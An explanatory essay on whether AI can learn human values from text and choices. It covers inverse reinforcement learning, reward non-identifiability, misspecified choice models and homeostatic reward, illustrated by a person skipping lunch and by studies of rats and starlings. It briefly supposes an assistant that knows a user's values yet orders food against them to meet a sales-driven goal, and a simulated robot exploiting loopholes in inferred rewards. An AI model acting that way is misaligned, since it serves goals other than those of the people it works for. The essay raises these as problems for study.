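# Can AI learn human values from text and recorded choices, or must it take account of bodies and surroundings?

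## What is value learning, and what could it mean to say that it needs a body?

Value learning means having an AI system infer what people value from evidence such as their actions, choices, judgements or writing, so that it can act on those values. Researchers pursue it because nobody knows how to write human values down as instructions. Soares (2015), in *The Value Learning Problem*, gives the example of a very capable machine with the goal of curing cancer. That goal doesn't rule out stealing resources or kidnapping people to experiment on, and a programmer who listed everything the machine must leave alone could never be sure the list was complete. With value learning, the machine would learn what matters from examples, much as software learns to recognise cats from pictures rather than from a definition of a cat.

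Researchers disagree about whether text and recorded choices are enough for an AI to learn human values. Some think a learner will go wrong if it ignores the bodies and surroundings in which people come to value things, while others think this evidence already contains what a learner needs. Much of the disagreement is expressed in terms of "embodiment", a word people use for at least four different claims.

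### A week without lunch

Suppose an AI assistant runs on Nora's phone and work computer and can see her calendar, card payments and messages. She eats no lunch from Monday to Friday. What does she want, and what should the assistant do?

Nora may be fasting for religious reasons, out of money until payday, or trying to finish a report. The canteen may be shut, or a new medicine may have taken away her appetite. Her behaviour is the same in every case, but the helpful response is different. If an assistant orders her a sandwich at noon, that helps her if she is busy with the report but is the wrong thing to do if she is fasting.

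Researchers usually represent what she wants as a reward function, a rule that gives each situation or action a number for how good it is. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a system starts with such a rule and learns by trial and error to behave in ways that score highly. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with observed behaviour and infers the reward function that would explain it. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, gave three methods for doing this. They also found that many reward functions fit the same behaviour, which is still a problem. For example, five missed lunches fit a rule on which lunch is worth −1 just as well as a rule on which lunch is worth 3 and breaking a fast is worth −10. Identifiability means that the available data could, in principle, single out one reward function.

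An assistant that copied Nora instead of learning what she values would leave lunch out of her calendar, as she does. Rohin Shah's post *What is ambitious value learning?* points out that imitation can at best match what people manage for themselves, whereas a system that knew what they cared about could do better.

Another kind of evidence is preference data, meaning records of which of two or more options a person chose or judged better. The assistant might draft two replies to a colleague's lunch invitation and note which one Nora sends. The record usually contains the options and her choice, but not that she was dizzy at the time or had four euros in her account.

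Today's language models learn first from writing and then from preference data. Developers train a model to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of writing, often with images and sound added. The model picks up a good deal about what people want, because people write about it constantly. Developers then have people compare pairs of answers, or have another AI model compare them according to written principles, and use these judgments to adjust the model. In one common version, they train a separate "reward model" to predict the judgments, then train the language model to give answers that the reward model scores highly.

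*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike and colleagues, 2018) treats inverse reinforcement learning as one variety of this approach, with behaviour as the feedback. Behaviour is an awkward sort of feedback because it is much easier to say that you would like coffee at eight every morning than to make it yourself at eight for several days so that a machine can work it out. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) recasts the problem as a game between a person who knows the reward function and a robot that doesn't. Both are scored by the person's reward function, which gives the person a reason to explain it and the robot a reason to learn it, so Nora could just tell the assistant why she isn't eating.

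### Bodies, surroundings and symbols

Every computer is a physical object, so in a trivial sense every AI system has a body, as Millhouse, Moses and Mitchell (2022) observe in *Embodied, Situated, and Grounded Intelligence*, their report on a Santa Fe Institute workshop. Embodiment here means having a body that also senses, acts, has needs and can be damaged. Embodied cognition is the view that such a body shapes thinking as well as carrying out the brain's commands. In *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence*, Rafiee and Sutton (2026) credit this view to Andy Clark's 1997 work and discuss it alongside the "enactivism" of Francisco Varela and colleagues (1991), the view that a creature makes sense of its world by acting in it.

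Interoception is the sensing of the body's internal state, such as hunger, heartbeat or pain. The word goes back to the physiologist Charles Sherrington, who in 1906 described an "interoceptive" field, chiefly the lining of the gut. Interoception helps the body keep internal quantities such as temperature or blood sugar within a workable range, a process called homeostasis. When Nora's blood sugar falls, she feels hungry, and the hunger has a valence, which is how pleasant or unpleasant something feels or is judged to be. The feeling and the judgement can differ. Her hunger may feel bad while she judges it good because it is part of her fast.

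Nora's ecological situation is the surroundings she acts in: what is available, what it costs, how reliable it is and who else is there. The psychologist James Gibson (1979) used "affordance" for an action that a particular environment makes possible for a particular body. Eating at a canteen up two flights of stairs is an affordance for most of her colleagues, but not for Nora if she has broken her ankle. A learner can work this out only by combining where the canteen is with the state of her ankle.

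Finally, grounding is the link between a symbol and the experience or thing it stands for. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, Harnad (1990) asked how a program's symbols could mean anything to the program itself, and not just to the people reading its output. He compared the program to someone trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary, where every entry leads only to more Chinese. A speaker of another language might manage it, as cryptologists have with ancient scripts, by drawing on that language and their knowledge of the world. Harnad thought that a learner with no first language would go from entry to entry forever, and that a purely symbolic mind was closer to this second case.

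Harnad's remedy was to tie some elementary words to sensory input by having the system learn, for example, which features reliably distinguish horses from other things. The system can then learn other words from descriptions that use the first ones. If it had grounded words for eating and for choosing, it could pick up "fasting" from a definition. He asked for sensory input, which a camera can supply, but not for hunger or a body that could starve. His argument was aimed at programs that manipulate symbols by explicit rules. He denied that neural networks were symbol systems in that sense, and he thought them a natural candidate for connecting words to the senses. Today's language models are neural networks that developers train largely on symbols, so his argument alone doesn't settle their case.

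Millhouse and colleagues describe another reading of the problem, as a question about what gives a representation its meaning. A frog that snaps at small dark moving things might be representing flies or ants, and on this reading only the habitat and history of its species determine which. A philosopher with this worry could remain unsatisfied even if an assistant dealt correctly with hungry people for years, but the practical version of the problem matters more for Nora.

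### Four claims under one word

"Value learning needs a body" can mean any of these:

- The claim about the learner's body: the AI system must itself have a body to learn human values.
- The claim about the model of the person: the AI system needs no body but must represent the person's bodily state and surroundings.
- The claim about the data: text and recorded choices lack information about values that only sensory or physical data supply.
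- The claim about motivation: a system may know human values without a body but will not be moved by them without one.

Suppose Nora types to her AI assistant, "I'm fasting until Friday, please don't mention food." The assistant stores this, expects her to be tired by three o'clock, and moves a difficult meeting to the morning. It represents her bodily state without having a body, and it learned of that state from text. So someone can accept the claim about the model of the person while rejecting the claims about the learner's body and the data.

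If the assistant were a household robot, with touch sensors, joints that wear out and a battery to keep charged, it could still log five missed lunches and conclude that Nora dislikes lunch. Its model of Nora would not include her needs just because the robot had needs of its own.

If Nora hasn't noticed that the pills are dulling her appetite, she has written nothing about it and couldn't explain it if the assistant asked. A glucose sensor on her arm might show that something was off. If no amount of text could make up for the sensor, the claim about the data would be true in this case, even though the assistant would still have no body.

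Even an assistant that knows all about the fast might lack the motivation to respect it, and order a pizza because its developers trained it to increase food orders. Soares uses contraception as an analogy: people can understand that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction without concluding that they ought to give up contraceptives. A machine could likewise understand what its makers intended and pursue something else. Giving the machine the person's own desires would not solve this. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that a robot which learns that someone wants coffee should not start wanting coffee; it should have the fixed aim of serving that person, whatever the person turns out to want. The claim about motivation goes well beyond the pizza example, because it adds that only a body could supply the missing motivation.

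People tend to make these claims together. Those who think a learner must have a body often think so because having a body is how one gets certain information. They then need to say whether recordings from someone else's body would be enough.

### What would count as evidence

Any test of whether an AI has learned someone's values needs a standard to check against, and there is no agreed one. McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, reviewed 172 papers on making AI systems act in line with human values. They found that the papers' definitions of that task, when they gave one, were "diverse and often shallow". Sotala, in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, argues that no satisfactory definition of human values exists and that preference alone won't serve as one. The choice of definition can bias the test. Defining values as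 whatever people choose almost guarantees that records of choices will do best, while defining them as partly bodily feelings makes the body relevant from the start. A fairer standard might be Nora's own judgment, a month later, of whether the assistant helped.

It also matters whether a body is necessary or just useful. At the Santa Fe workshop, the computer scientist Percy Liang described models that learn to predict sequences of images, such as the steps in making a peanut butter sandwich. In Millhouse and colleagues' account of the talk, adding labels for the actions mostly shortened training and did little to improve performance. Similarly, a body might help an AI learn values faster but not much better.

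A single system that has never had a body would disprove the claim that the learner needs one if it judged what people value as well as other people do in unfamiliar cases, including those involving hunger and pain. Evidence for the claim is harder to get, because a bodiless system that does badly may have had too little data. Some of the workshop's participants suggested recording what infants see and hear and training an AI system on the recordings. They had learning in general in mind, but the design also applies to learning values. If a system that explores for itself learns things that a system with equally rich recordings never does, then having a body matters beyond the information it gathers. Patients with near-total paralysis report little loss of mental ability, but this is limited evidence against the claim because they had moved about for years before the paralysis.

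To test the claim about the model of the person, suppose two assistants have the same log of Nora's week, but only one represents the fast, her bank balance and the canteen's opening hours. Both will predict that she skips lunch on Friday. The following Monday is more informative because the fast is over. Soares retells a parable about software trained to spot tanks hidden in woods. It did very well on photographs held back from the same batch but badly on new ones, because all the tank pictures came from a cloudy day and the software had learned to detect brightness. The test of the assistants likewise can't show anything until the circumstances change. If the assistant with the richer model then predicts better, that supports the claim. Equally good predictions from the other assistant through many such changes would be evidence against the claim, unless someone finds that it tracks hunger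 and money internally. A language model might do that without being designed to, so the test involves examining the system's internals as well as its answers.

The claim about the data can be tested by giving the same learner different data. One version gets text and choices, and may ask Nora questions. Another also gets her heart rate, her glucose readings and video of her day. The claim gains support if the physical data keep improving the system's judgements no matter how much text the first version reads or how many questions it asks, and loses support if the gap closes. A commenter at the workshop worried that some data, such as data about one's own emotional responses, may be easy for a human to have but very hard or impossible to collect for training. If so, the nearest substitute for this test is to study people who lack a sense or a bodily feeling and see what they learn from talk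 alone.

If a system correctly answers that Nora would hate the pizza and then orders it, this shows that a system can know what someone values without being motivated to act on it, but not that a body would have supplied the motivation. One could test that by comparing two systems with the same knowledge of Nora, only one of which has needs of its own, in situations where they would gain by ignoring her. Rafiee and Sutton give a reason to expect a difference. On the enactive view, a living thing has standards of success and failure because it must keep itself going, whereas a language model's standards come from outside. But a standard that comes from a robot's need to keep its battery charged primarily concerns the battery, so the experiment would have to measure whether the robot with needs treats Nora any better. If a system without a body kept acting on her values when it had something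 to gain by ignoring them, that would be evidence against the claim that value learning needs a body.

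## What does behaviour reveal about values, and what does it leave open?

Inverse reinforcement learning, as Ng and Russell formulated it in 2000, assumes that a person acts to collect a lot of reward over time, and tries to infer the reward function from the person's actions. First, several reward functions often fit the same actions, even when we know exactly how people turn rewards into choices. Second, we may not know how people do this, which makes the reward function much harder to infer.

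### From rewards to choices

The usual model is a Markov decision process. It has a set of states s, the situations a person can be in, and a set of actions a. The transition probability p(s′|s,a) is the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′. The reward r(s,a) is a number for taking action a in state s. Each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by the discount factor γ, which is between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.5, a reward of 4 on the next step is worth 2 now.

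The value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of wherever it leads:

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γE[V(s′)]

Here E is the average over the possible next states, and V(s′) is the value of the best action available in s′. A perfectly consistent person would always take the action with the highest Q. Real people don't, so most researchers use a noisy-rational choice model, in which the probability of an action grows exponentially with its value:

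P(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a)/σ) / Σ_b exp(Q(s,b)/σ)

The sum runs over all the actions b available in s, and σ sets the amount of noise. If σ is 1 and there are two options, a person picks the better one 73% of the time when it is worth 1 more, and 95% of the time when it is worth 3 more.

Economists were using almost the same model, called "dynamic discrete choice", more than a decade before Ng and Russell. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) brings the two fields together. Economists mostly want to predict what people would do under an untried policy, such as a much lower Danish tax on new cars, whereas machine-learning researchers mostly want a machine that acts as people would like it to. In the largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of, researchers fitted a reward function with 360 million parameters to 110 million Google Maps trips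 and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16–24%.

Machine-learning researchers explain the noise in people's choices by assuming that people randomise, while economists assume that people always take the best option but respond to something the observer can't see, such as a headache or hunger. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that the two models give identical choice probabilities once their scales match, so no record of choices can show which is right.

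### Two reward functions, one pattern of behaviour

Take Nora on a day when she isn't fasting. She is either at her desk or in the canteen, and at each step she stays where she is or walks to the other place. Let γ be 0.5 and σ be 1. Here are two reward functions she might have:

| Action | Food rule | Walking rule |
|---|---|---|
| Stay at the desk | 1 | 1 |
| Walk to the canteen | 0 | 2 |
| Stay in the canteen | 3 | 1 |
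| Walk back to the desk | 0 | −4 |

Under the food rule, Nora likes being in the canteen and doesn't mind the walk in either direction. Under the walking rule, she likes the canteen no more than her desk, but she enjoys the walk there and hates the walk back.

Under the food rule, staying in the canteen for good is worth 3 + 1.5 + 0.75 and so on, which adds up to 6. Walking there from the desk is therefore worth 0 + 0.5 × 6 = 3. Staying at the desk for one more step and then walking is worth 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2.5. Under the walking rule, staying in the canteen for good is worth only 2, but walking there is worth 2 + 0.5 × 2 = 3, and staying at the desk for one more step is again worth 2.5. Walking wins by half a point either way, so both rules predict that she leaves her desk for the canteen 62% of the time. Once she is in the canteen, staying beats leaving by 4.5 points under both rules, and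 both predict that she stays 99% of the time. A log of a million such choices would not help. (These sums assume that Nora expects to choose the best action from then on. If she allows for her own future lapses the numbers change, but the two rules still match.)

There is a recipe for producing such pairs. Choose any function Φ that attaches a number to each state, and define a new reward:

r′(s,a) = r(s,a) + γE[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s)

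Setting Φ to 0 at the desk and 4 in the canteen turns the food rule into the walking rule. The extra terms subtract an amount for the state Nora leaves and add an amount for the state she reaches. The amount added on arrival cancels the amount subtracted at the next departure, leaving only the Φ(s) subtracted for the state she starts in. This is the same for every action in s, and choice probabilities depend only on differences between the values of actions, so her behaviour stays the same.

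Machine-learning researchers call this "potential-based shaping", after work by Ng and colleagues in 1999. Kang credits the economists Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar (2002) with the converse, that given the transition probabilities, the discount factor and the choice rule, two reward functions that produce the same behaviour must differ by a term of this form. So behaviour determines the reward function only up to a choice of Φ. The example helps show why, since there are four rewards to find, but Nora's behaviour supplies only two independent numbers, how often she walks from each place.

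As long as nothing in the office changes, this hardly matters, because an assistant with either rule predicts Nora's choices equally well. Now suppose someone locks the canteen, so that setting off for it just brings her back to her desk. Under the food rule, staying is better by 1, so she sets off 27% of the time. Under the walking rule, setting off is better by 1, so an assistant that had learned this rule would predict that she still sets off 73% of the time.

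### When the choice rule is unknown as well

So far we have assumed that the learner knows how Nora turns rewards into choices. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann dropped that assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018). Suppose that Nora always goes to the canteen and stays there. She may have some reward function R and always take the best action. She may have the opposite reward function, −R, and always take the worst action according to it. Or she may value nothing and just follow the rule "go to the canteen and stay there". Her behaviour is the same in each case, but if R is her true reward function, an assistant that pursued −R would work against her.

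This problem is deeper than shaping, because watching Nora in a second environment can distinguish the food rule from the walking rule, but maximising R and minimising −R produce the same actions in every possible environment.

Preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists normally would, doesn't help here. Turning "takes the best action for R" into "takes the worst action for −R" adds only two minus signs, and the fixed rule needs no reward function at all. The true account of a human being is probably long. Nora's would have to include what she values and the particular ways she falls short of it, such as putting things off, forgetting, or misjudging how long a report will take. If anything, a preference for short explanations pushes the learner away from the truth. *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) summarises the result as showing that simplicity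 isn't enough, in general, to recover someone's true preferences.

We know from our general knowledge of people, which isn't in Nora's log, that she doesn't always do what she likes least. Schwarzer and colleagues also cite work by Owain Evans and colleagues (2016) in which people had little trouble allowing for each other's lapses. The theorem leaves open whether that skill depends on having felt hungry or tired oneself.

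A real assistant would have trouble with less extreme cases. For example, Nora works until eight on four evenings out of five, although she tells everyone she means to leave at six. Either she likes working late more than she admits, or she keeps failing to do what she wants.

### When the assumed choice rule is slightly wrong

Under the noisy-rational model with σ at 1, odds of four to one mean that working until eight is worth about 1.4 points more to Nora than leaving at six. If she actually wants to leave but keeps getting absorbed in her work, the model's estimate has the wrong sign.

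Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate (2022) studied such errors in general. Schwarzer and colleagues report that Skalse and Abate proved that a wrong model of behaviour almost always leads to a wrong reward function. Skalse and Abate also worked out when the noisy-rational model is safe to use. With unlimited data, it identifies the right actions if the person takes the best action more often than any other, even if the rest of the model is wrong. Nora does not meet this condition in the evenings.

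Joey Hong, Kush Bhatia and Anca Dragan (2023) showed that when actions are continuous, such as how far to turn a steering wheel, an arbitrarily small error in the model of the person can produce an almost arbitrarily large error in the inferred reward. Their result doesn't establish how often this happens. The canteen example shows how small differences in behaviour can hide large differences in value. If Nora stays there 98.9% of the time, the noisy-rational model puts the gap between staying and leaving at 4.5 points. If she stays 99.9% of the time, the gap is 6.9. A learner that misjudged her rate of absent-minded departures by about one percentage point would be off by about half the original estimate.

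More data doesn't fix a wrong model. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) shows that ten times as many demonstrations cut the squared error in the estimated reward function to about a tenth. This guarantee covers reward functions that are weighted sums of known features, and it holds even when none of them reproduces the person's behaviour. But in that case the estimate approaches the best-fitting reward function in the model, which may not be the person's. The error measure also gives most weight to the parts of the reward function that affect behaviour, so mistakes that never show up in what people do barely count towards it.

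### Watching the same person somewhere else

The two rules predict different behaviour when the canteen is locked, so watching Nora then can tell them apart. With the door locked, staying and setting off both leave her at her desk with the same future, so any difference in how often she does them must come from the immediate rewards. If she sets off 27% of the time, we can rule out the walking rule. Together with the earlier log, this leaves only the food rule and versions of it that add the same constant to every reward. Rawat and Rust report a general theorem by Haoyang Cao and colleagues (2021) that observing someone in two environments with sufficiently different transition probabilities identifies the reward function up to a constant.

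The theorem assumes that the reward function stays the same in both places and that Nora knows what has changed. If nobody has told her that the canteen is shut, she will walk there under the food rule too, and the learner will conclude that she enjoys the walk. Economists usually deal with this by assuming that people's beliefs match the true probabilities, which Rawat and Rust call a strong assumption. Sometimes researchers can instead start from a known reward and infer beliefs. Professional tennis players presumably want to win, so Axel Anderson and colleagues (2025) took that as the reward and used players' serves to infer what they believed about which serves win.

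Even when an observer knows what an agent is rewarded for, the agent's choices can be hard to predict because they also depend on its beliefs. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) imagine an AI system that chooses between two treatments while an observer sees how well each patient does. The system has correctly learned what each treatment does for ordinary patients. It then meets patients taking a second drug that holds their blood pressure at an improved level. Bellot and colleagues construct two sets of beliefs that fit everything the system has done so far but favour opposite treatments for the new patients. On a scale from −1 to 1, the system could believe that one treatment's advantage over the other is anywhere from −0.4 to 0.8. Past behaviour can sometimes rule out a choice, mainly when the new circumstances were already common in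 the old environment. The paper is about AI agents, but people also act on beliefs about how the world works, so their choices can be hard to predict for the same reason.

### Assuming part of the answer

If nobody can watch Nora in a second environment, the learner can assume it knows one reward in each state. If it assumes that walking is worth 0 in both directions, the food rule is the only candidate left.

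Kang calls this assumption a normalisation rather than a restriction, because a model that includes it can still fit any pattern of choices. Rawat and Rust call it "far from innocuous". Both descriptions are correct, but the second matters more for value learning. If Nora does enjoy the walk, a learner that sets its value to 0 will infer the food rule and predict her choices correctly every day until the canteen closes, when its predictions will fail. The log would contain no earlier sign of the mistake. The assumption therefore needs support from outside the choice data, and sometimes that support exists. For example, Peter Lee and colleagues (2026), who studied readers of serialised fiction, could reasonably say that someone who stops reading a story gets nothing further from it.

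Another option is to restrict the reward function. Justin Fu and colleagues (2018) assumed that rewards depend on the state a creature is in and not on the action it takes. They tested this on a simulated four-legged "ant" by disabling two of its legs. A method that imitates behaviour without separating rewards from circumstances failed completely, but the reward function they recovered let the ant learn a new crawling gait. Kang shows that the theoretical guarantee behind this method holds only under several further conditions, including that actions have no random effects, and that the old ambiguity returns if any of them fails.

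Assumptions of this kind can work for people too. Rawat and Rust point to a study by Petra Todd and Kenneth Wolpin (2006), who fitted a model to the control group of a field experiment and accurately predicted how the treatment group would change its behaviour. So the theorems don't make values unlearnable in practice, but they do mean that a good fit to past choices isn't evidence that the assumptions are right. Todd and Wolpin's result does provide evidence, because their model predicted behaviour in circumstances different from those it was fitted to.

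### Learning from cases where the goal is known

Schwarzer and colleagues use examples to learn how people choose, rather than assuming it in advance. In Supervised Reward Inference, they train a neural network on recordings of behaviour on many tasks, together with the true rewards for a sample of states in each task. The network learns to predict rewards directly from the recordings, and can then predict the rewards in a new task from behaviour on that task.

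They tested this on a simulated robot arm, with 1,280 training tasks, 100 recordings per task and 10,000 reward labels per task. In one experiment the task was to pick up an object and put it somewhere, but the recordings only showed the arm reaching towards the goal, as a person might point. A robot trained on the inferred rewards closed 82% of the distance to the goal, compared with 90% for a robot trained on the true rewards. Methods that treat the recordings as attempts at the task made no progress. In other recordings the arm consistently headed for the wrong place, in the extreme case the mirror image of the goal. The method still did very well as long as the error was regular enough to undo. This bears directly on Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, because labelled examples make it easy to spot someone who always does the opposite of what they want, which is impossible from behaviour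 alone.

The method depends on the labels, though, and here they came from a simulator. The arm's behaviour was also scripted, not human. With 80 training tasks, 100 labels per task and recordings of an arm circling the wrong place, the robot closed only 2% of the distance on the pick-and-place job. When the labels left gaps, the inferred rewards sometimes had loopholes that the robot exploited. The guarantee also requires new behaviour to come from the same distribution as the training behaviour. To use the method on Nora, someone would need many cases in which they already knew what people like her valued. Schwarzer and colleagues suggest estimating rewards from sparse annotations, preferences or facial expressions, but call this an open problem.

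### What comparisons add

Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, describe each piece of evidence as a constraint on the reward function. A demonstration by someone who acts optimally rules out any reward function under which different behaviour would have been better. A pairwise comparison rules out any reward function that gives the rejected option a higher total reward. A learner with both kinds of evidence keeps only the reward functions that satisfy all the constraints.

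Comparisons are useful because they can cover things that the log never isolates. For example, we could ask Nora whether she prefers one more step of work at her desk or the walk to the canteen. She would prefer the work under the food rule, which values the work at 1 and the walk at 0, but the walk under the walking rule, which values them at 1 and 2. Her answer can therefore distinguish the two rules, which a million recorded choices could not.

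It does so only if she judges the walk on its own. If she thinks about the lunch at the end of it, she is comparing 2.5 with 3 under both rules, and her answer adds no information. So the learner has to know which question she was answering. It also needs a model of her mistakes. The common choice, the Bradley–Terry–Luce model, has the same exponential form as before: the probability that she prefers an option is proportional to the exponential of its total reward. If her mistakes are more systematic than this, the errors that Skalse and Abate studied can recur. Someone who always picked the option she liked less would give the same answers as someone with the opposite values who always picked the option she liked more.

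Lazzati and Metelli say that most existing methods pick an arbitrary reward function from those that fit the observed behaviour and treat it as the true one. They propose instead choosing the action whose worst result under any of those functions is least bad. Suppose an AI assistant sees that Nora has skipped lunch, and she is either fasting or busy. If bringing her a sandwich would lose her 10 points when she is fasting, and not bringing one would lose her 3 when she is busy, the assistant should leave her alone. If asking her would lose her only 1 point, it should ask. This limits the harm from not knowing her values, but when even the best available choice has an unacceptable worst case, the assistant needs more evidence.

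### Does the missing information have to be bodily?

These theorems don't require the extra information to come from a body. Nora's behaviour when the canteen is locked can settle which rule she follows, but so can her written answer to a well-posed question. In the case of the skipped lunches, the assistant would learn more from one typed sentence about her fast than from a week of glucose readings.

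Bodily measurements, like choices, need interpreting. A low glucose reading could mean that Nora is fasting and glad of it, or that she missed lunch and regrets it, so the learner still needs some assumption that connects glucose to what she wants. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument still applies when the log includes glucose readings, because an explanation that reverses her values can also fit the readings. A sensor might still be the easiest source of information to use, or the only practical one, if Nora hasn't noticed what her body is doing. That depends on what people can notice and report about themselves, which we can't learn from a theorem about reward functions.

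## What goes wrong when the learner ignores the person's bodily state and surroundings?

In the canteen example, Nora got the same reward for every step she spent in the canteen. In real life, lunch matters a great deal to her at noon and very little at half past one. A learner with no variable for hunger has to explain this change some other way, often by inferring the wrong values. Leaving out money, opening hours or other people causes the same kind of error.

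### Reward as a fall in drive

In most reinforcement learning, whoever builds the model decides what counts as a reward. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, derive rewards from the body instead. Each quantity that the body regulates has a set point h*, which is its ideal level. The "drive" D is the distance between the body's current state H and the set point:

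D(H) = (Σ_i |h*_i − h_i|^n)^(1/m)

The sum runs over the regulated quantities, and m and n control how steeply the drive grows. With both at 2, D is ordinary straight-line distance, as Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025), in *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*, note in a recent restatement of the theory. If an outcome changes the body's state by K, its reward is the fall in drive:

r(H,K) = D(H) − D(H + K)

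Suppose Nora's set point is 10 units of energy and 10 of water. A meal adds 4 units of energy and a drink adds 4 of water. At noon she has 4 energy and 9 water, so her drive is √(6² + 1²), or 6.083. A meal would bring it down to √(2² + 1²), or 2.236, which makes eating worth 3.85. A drink would push her water past the set point to 13 and raise her drive to 6.708, so drinking is worth −0.63. If she has to pick one of the two and follows the noisy-rational rule with σ at 1, she eats about 99% of the time. Here are the same sums for four moments in her day:

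| Nora's state (energy, water) | Worth of eating | Worth of drinking | Chance that she eats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry at noon (4, 9) | 3.85 | −0.63 | 99% |
| Just after that lunch (8, 9) | 0 | −1.37 | 80% |
| Thirsty in the afternoon (9, 4) | −0.63 | 3.85 | 1% |
| Hungry and thirsty (4, 4) | 2.16 | 2.16 | 50% |

Suppose a learner records what Nora picks but nothing about her body. If it observes her only at noon, it infers that food is worth about 4.5 points more to her than water, and predicts that she will nearly always choose food on a thirsty afternoon, when in fact she will nearly always choose water. If it observes her equally often in both states and pools the records, it finds that she chooses food half the time and infers that she doesn't care which she gets, which is wrong in both states. Developers who train a reward model on people's comparisons run the same risk when the right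 answer depends on a state that nobody recorded.

Both errors disappear if the learner treats energy and water as part of the state s, because a single reward function then fits noon and the afternoon. The learner can also learn the set point, which stays at 10 for both energy and water even as the worth of a meal changes from 3.85 to −0.63. It doesn't need a sensor for this, since Nora could just type, "I've had lunch but nothing to drink since breakfast."

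A learner that records a person's bodily state also needs some knowledge of how that state affects what the person wants. A learner that kept a separate estimate for every combination of ten energy levels and ten water levels would have to learn a hundred estimates, and it couldn't use records from noon to predict choices in the afternoon, when the levels had changed. If it knows the formula relating those levels to what the person wants, and how meals and drinks change the levels, it only has to learn two set points, one for energy and one for water. A learner that had read a great deal about thirsty people could manage without the formula.

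### What the formula explains

The last row of the table shows that one need can reduce the value of meeting another. Thirst lowers the value of a meal from 3.85 to 2.16, although Nora is just as short of energy. Keramati and Gutkin cite experiments in which animals short of calcium lost some of their appetite for phosphorus, and hungry animals lost interest in sex.

With straight-line distance, if Nora has all the water she needs, a meal is worth 4 to her whether she is 6 units short of energy or 8. But rats will press a lever more times for food when they have gone without for longer, so Keramati and Gutkin choose n larger than m, and m larger than 1. If n is 4 and m is 2, for example, the same meal is worth 32 to someone 6 units short and 48 to someone 8 units short. This choice also makes the simulated animal avoid risk, because one large shortage is worse than several small ones.

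Keramati and Gutkin prove that an animal which maximises its discounted rewards also minimises its discounted deviations from the set point. Yoshida and colleagues mention a link to potential-based shaping, which gives a quick way to see why. Suppose that instead of rewarding relief, we penalise Nora by (1 − γ)D at each step for the state she ends up in. The two reward functions differ by exactly a shaping term, with Φ equal to −D, so they produce the same behaviour. (If γ were 1, the penalty would vanish and the rewards would give her no reason to prefer a short period of hunger to a long one.) So even a learner that knows Nora's bodily state perfectly can't tell from her behaviour whether she is chasing relief or escaping discomfort.

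### Rats that changed their minds about salt

Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, trained twelve rats to dislike a metal lever. Whenever the lever slid into the cage, brine three times as salty as seawater flowed through a tube into the rat's mouth. After at least 50 pairings, the rats turned away when the lever appeared, and sometimes pressed themselves against the opposite wall. Robinson and Berridge then injected them with drugs that mimic a sodium shortage, a state the rats had never experienced. The next day the lever appeared without brine, and the rats went straight to it and sniffed and nibbled it.

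They did this at the first presentation, before they had tasted the brine in their new state, so they could not have learned that it was now pleasant. The rats were drawn about as strongly as before to a second lever, which signalled sugar, and still showed hardly any interest in a third, which signalled nothing. So the drugs hadn't simply made them keener on levers. Several days later, when their sodium was back to normal, their behaviour partly reversed. A learner that had recorded all their earlier retreats, but had no variable for sodium, would have predicted that they would retreat again.

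Salt may be an extreme case. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium*, another study of rats, found that the taste of salt reduced dopamine neurons' activity below its resting level in normal animals but caused large peaks in sodium-starved ones. The researchers knew of no other food that can either punish or reward an animal depending on its bodily state. Smaller shifts are common. For example, warmth feels better when we are cold, and food tastes better when we are hungry.

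Robinson and Berridge cite earlier experiments in which sodium-starved rats did not perform actions they had learned would bring them salt until they had tasted salt in that state. A shortage of sodium can apparently change how a rat responds to a cue without changing its learned habits. Someone who knew the rat's sodium level would still need to know whether a cue or a habit was guiding it.

### Starlings that remembered being hungry

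Starlings' choices can depend on how hungry they were in the past. In *Energetic state during learning affects foraging choices in starlings*, Marsh, Schuck-Paim and Kacelnik (2004) trained twelve wild-caught birds to peck at two coloured keys for food. Each bird learned to use one key when it was hungry and the other after it had eaten. The food was identical and the birds had equal practice with both keys, but when they could choose, they preferred the key they had learned to use when hungrier.

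Pompilio and Kacelnik, in *State-dependent learning and suboptimal choice*, then tested whether birds would wait longer for food to follow this preference. The key the birds had learned about after eating always delivered food in 10 seconds, while the key they had learned about when hungry took between 10 and 17.5 seconds, depending on the treatment. The birds still tended to favour the key they had learned about when hungry, though they took the extra delay into account. How hungry they were when they chose made no difference. Kacelnik, Vasconcelos and Monteiro (2022), in *Testing cognitive models of decision-making*, report consistent results from pigeons, fish and grasshoppers. They think an animal gives each food source a value when it learns about it, and later simply compares the stored values.

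The homeostatic formula would not predict this from the bird's current hunger alone. Two keys that deliver the same food at the same speed reduce the drive by the same amount, so the bird should be indifferent between them. The rats' case was different because their new state changed how the brine itself tasted. To predict a starling's choice, a learner needs to know the bird's past hunger as well as its current hunger.

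The learner then has to decide what the choice shows about the bird's interests. Suppose Nora got to know a noodle bar on days when she had skipped breakfast, and a quicker sandwich shop on days when she had eaten. If people form preferences as starlings do, she might keep preferring the noodle bar even if she would enjoy both lunches equally. An assistant built only to predict her choices should learn this preference, but if it is also meant to help her, it should perhaps mention that the sandwich shop is quicker.

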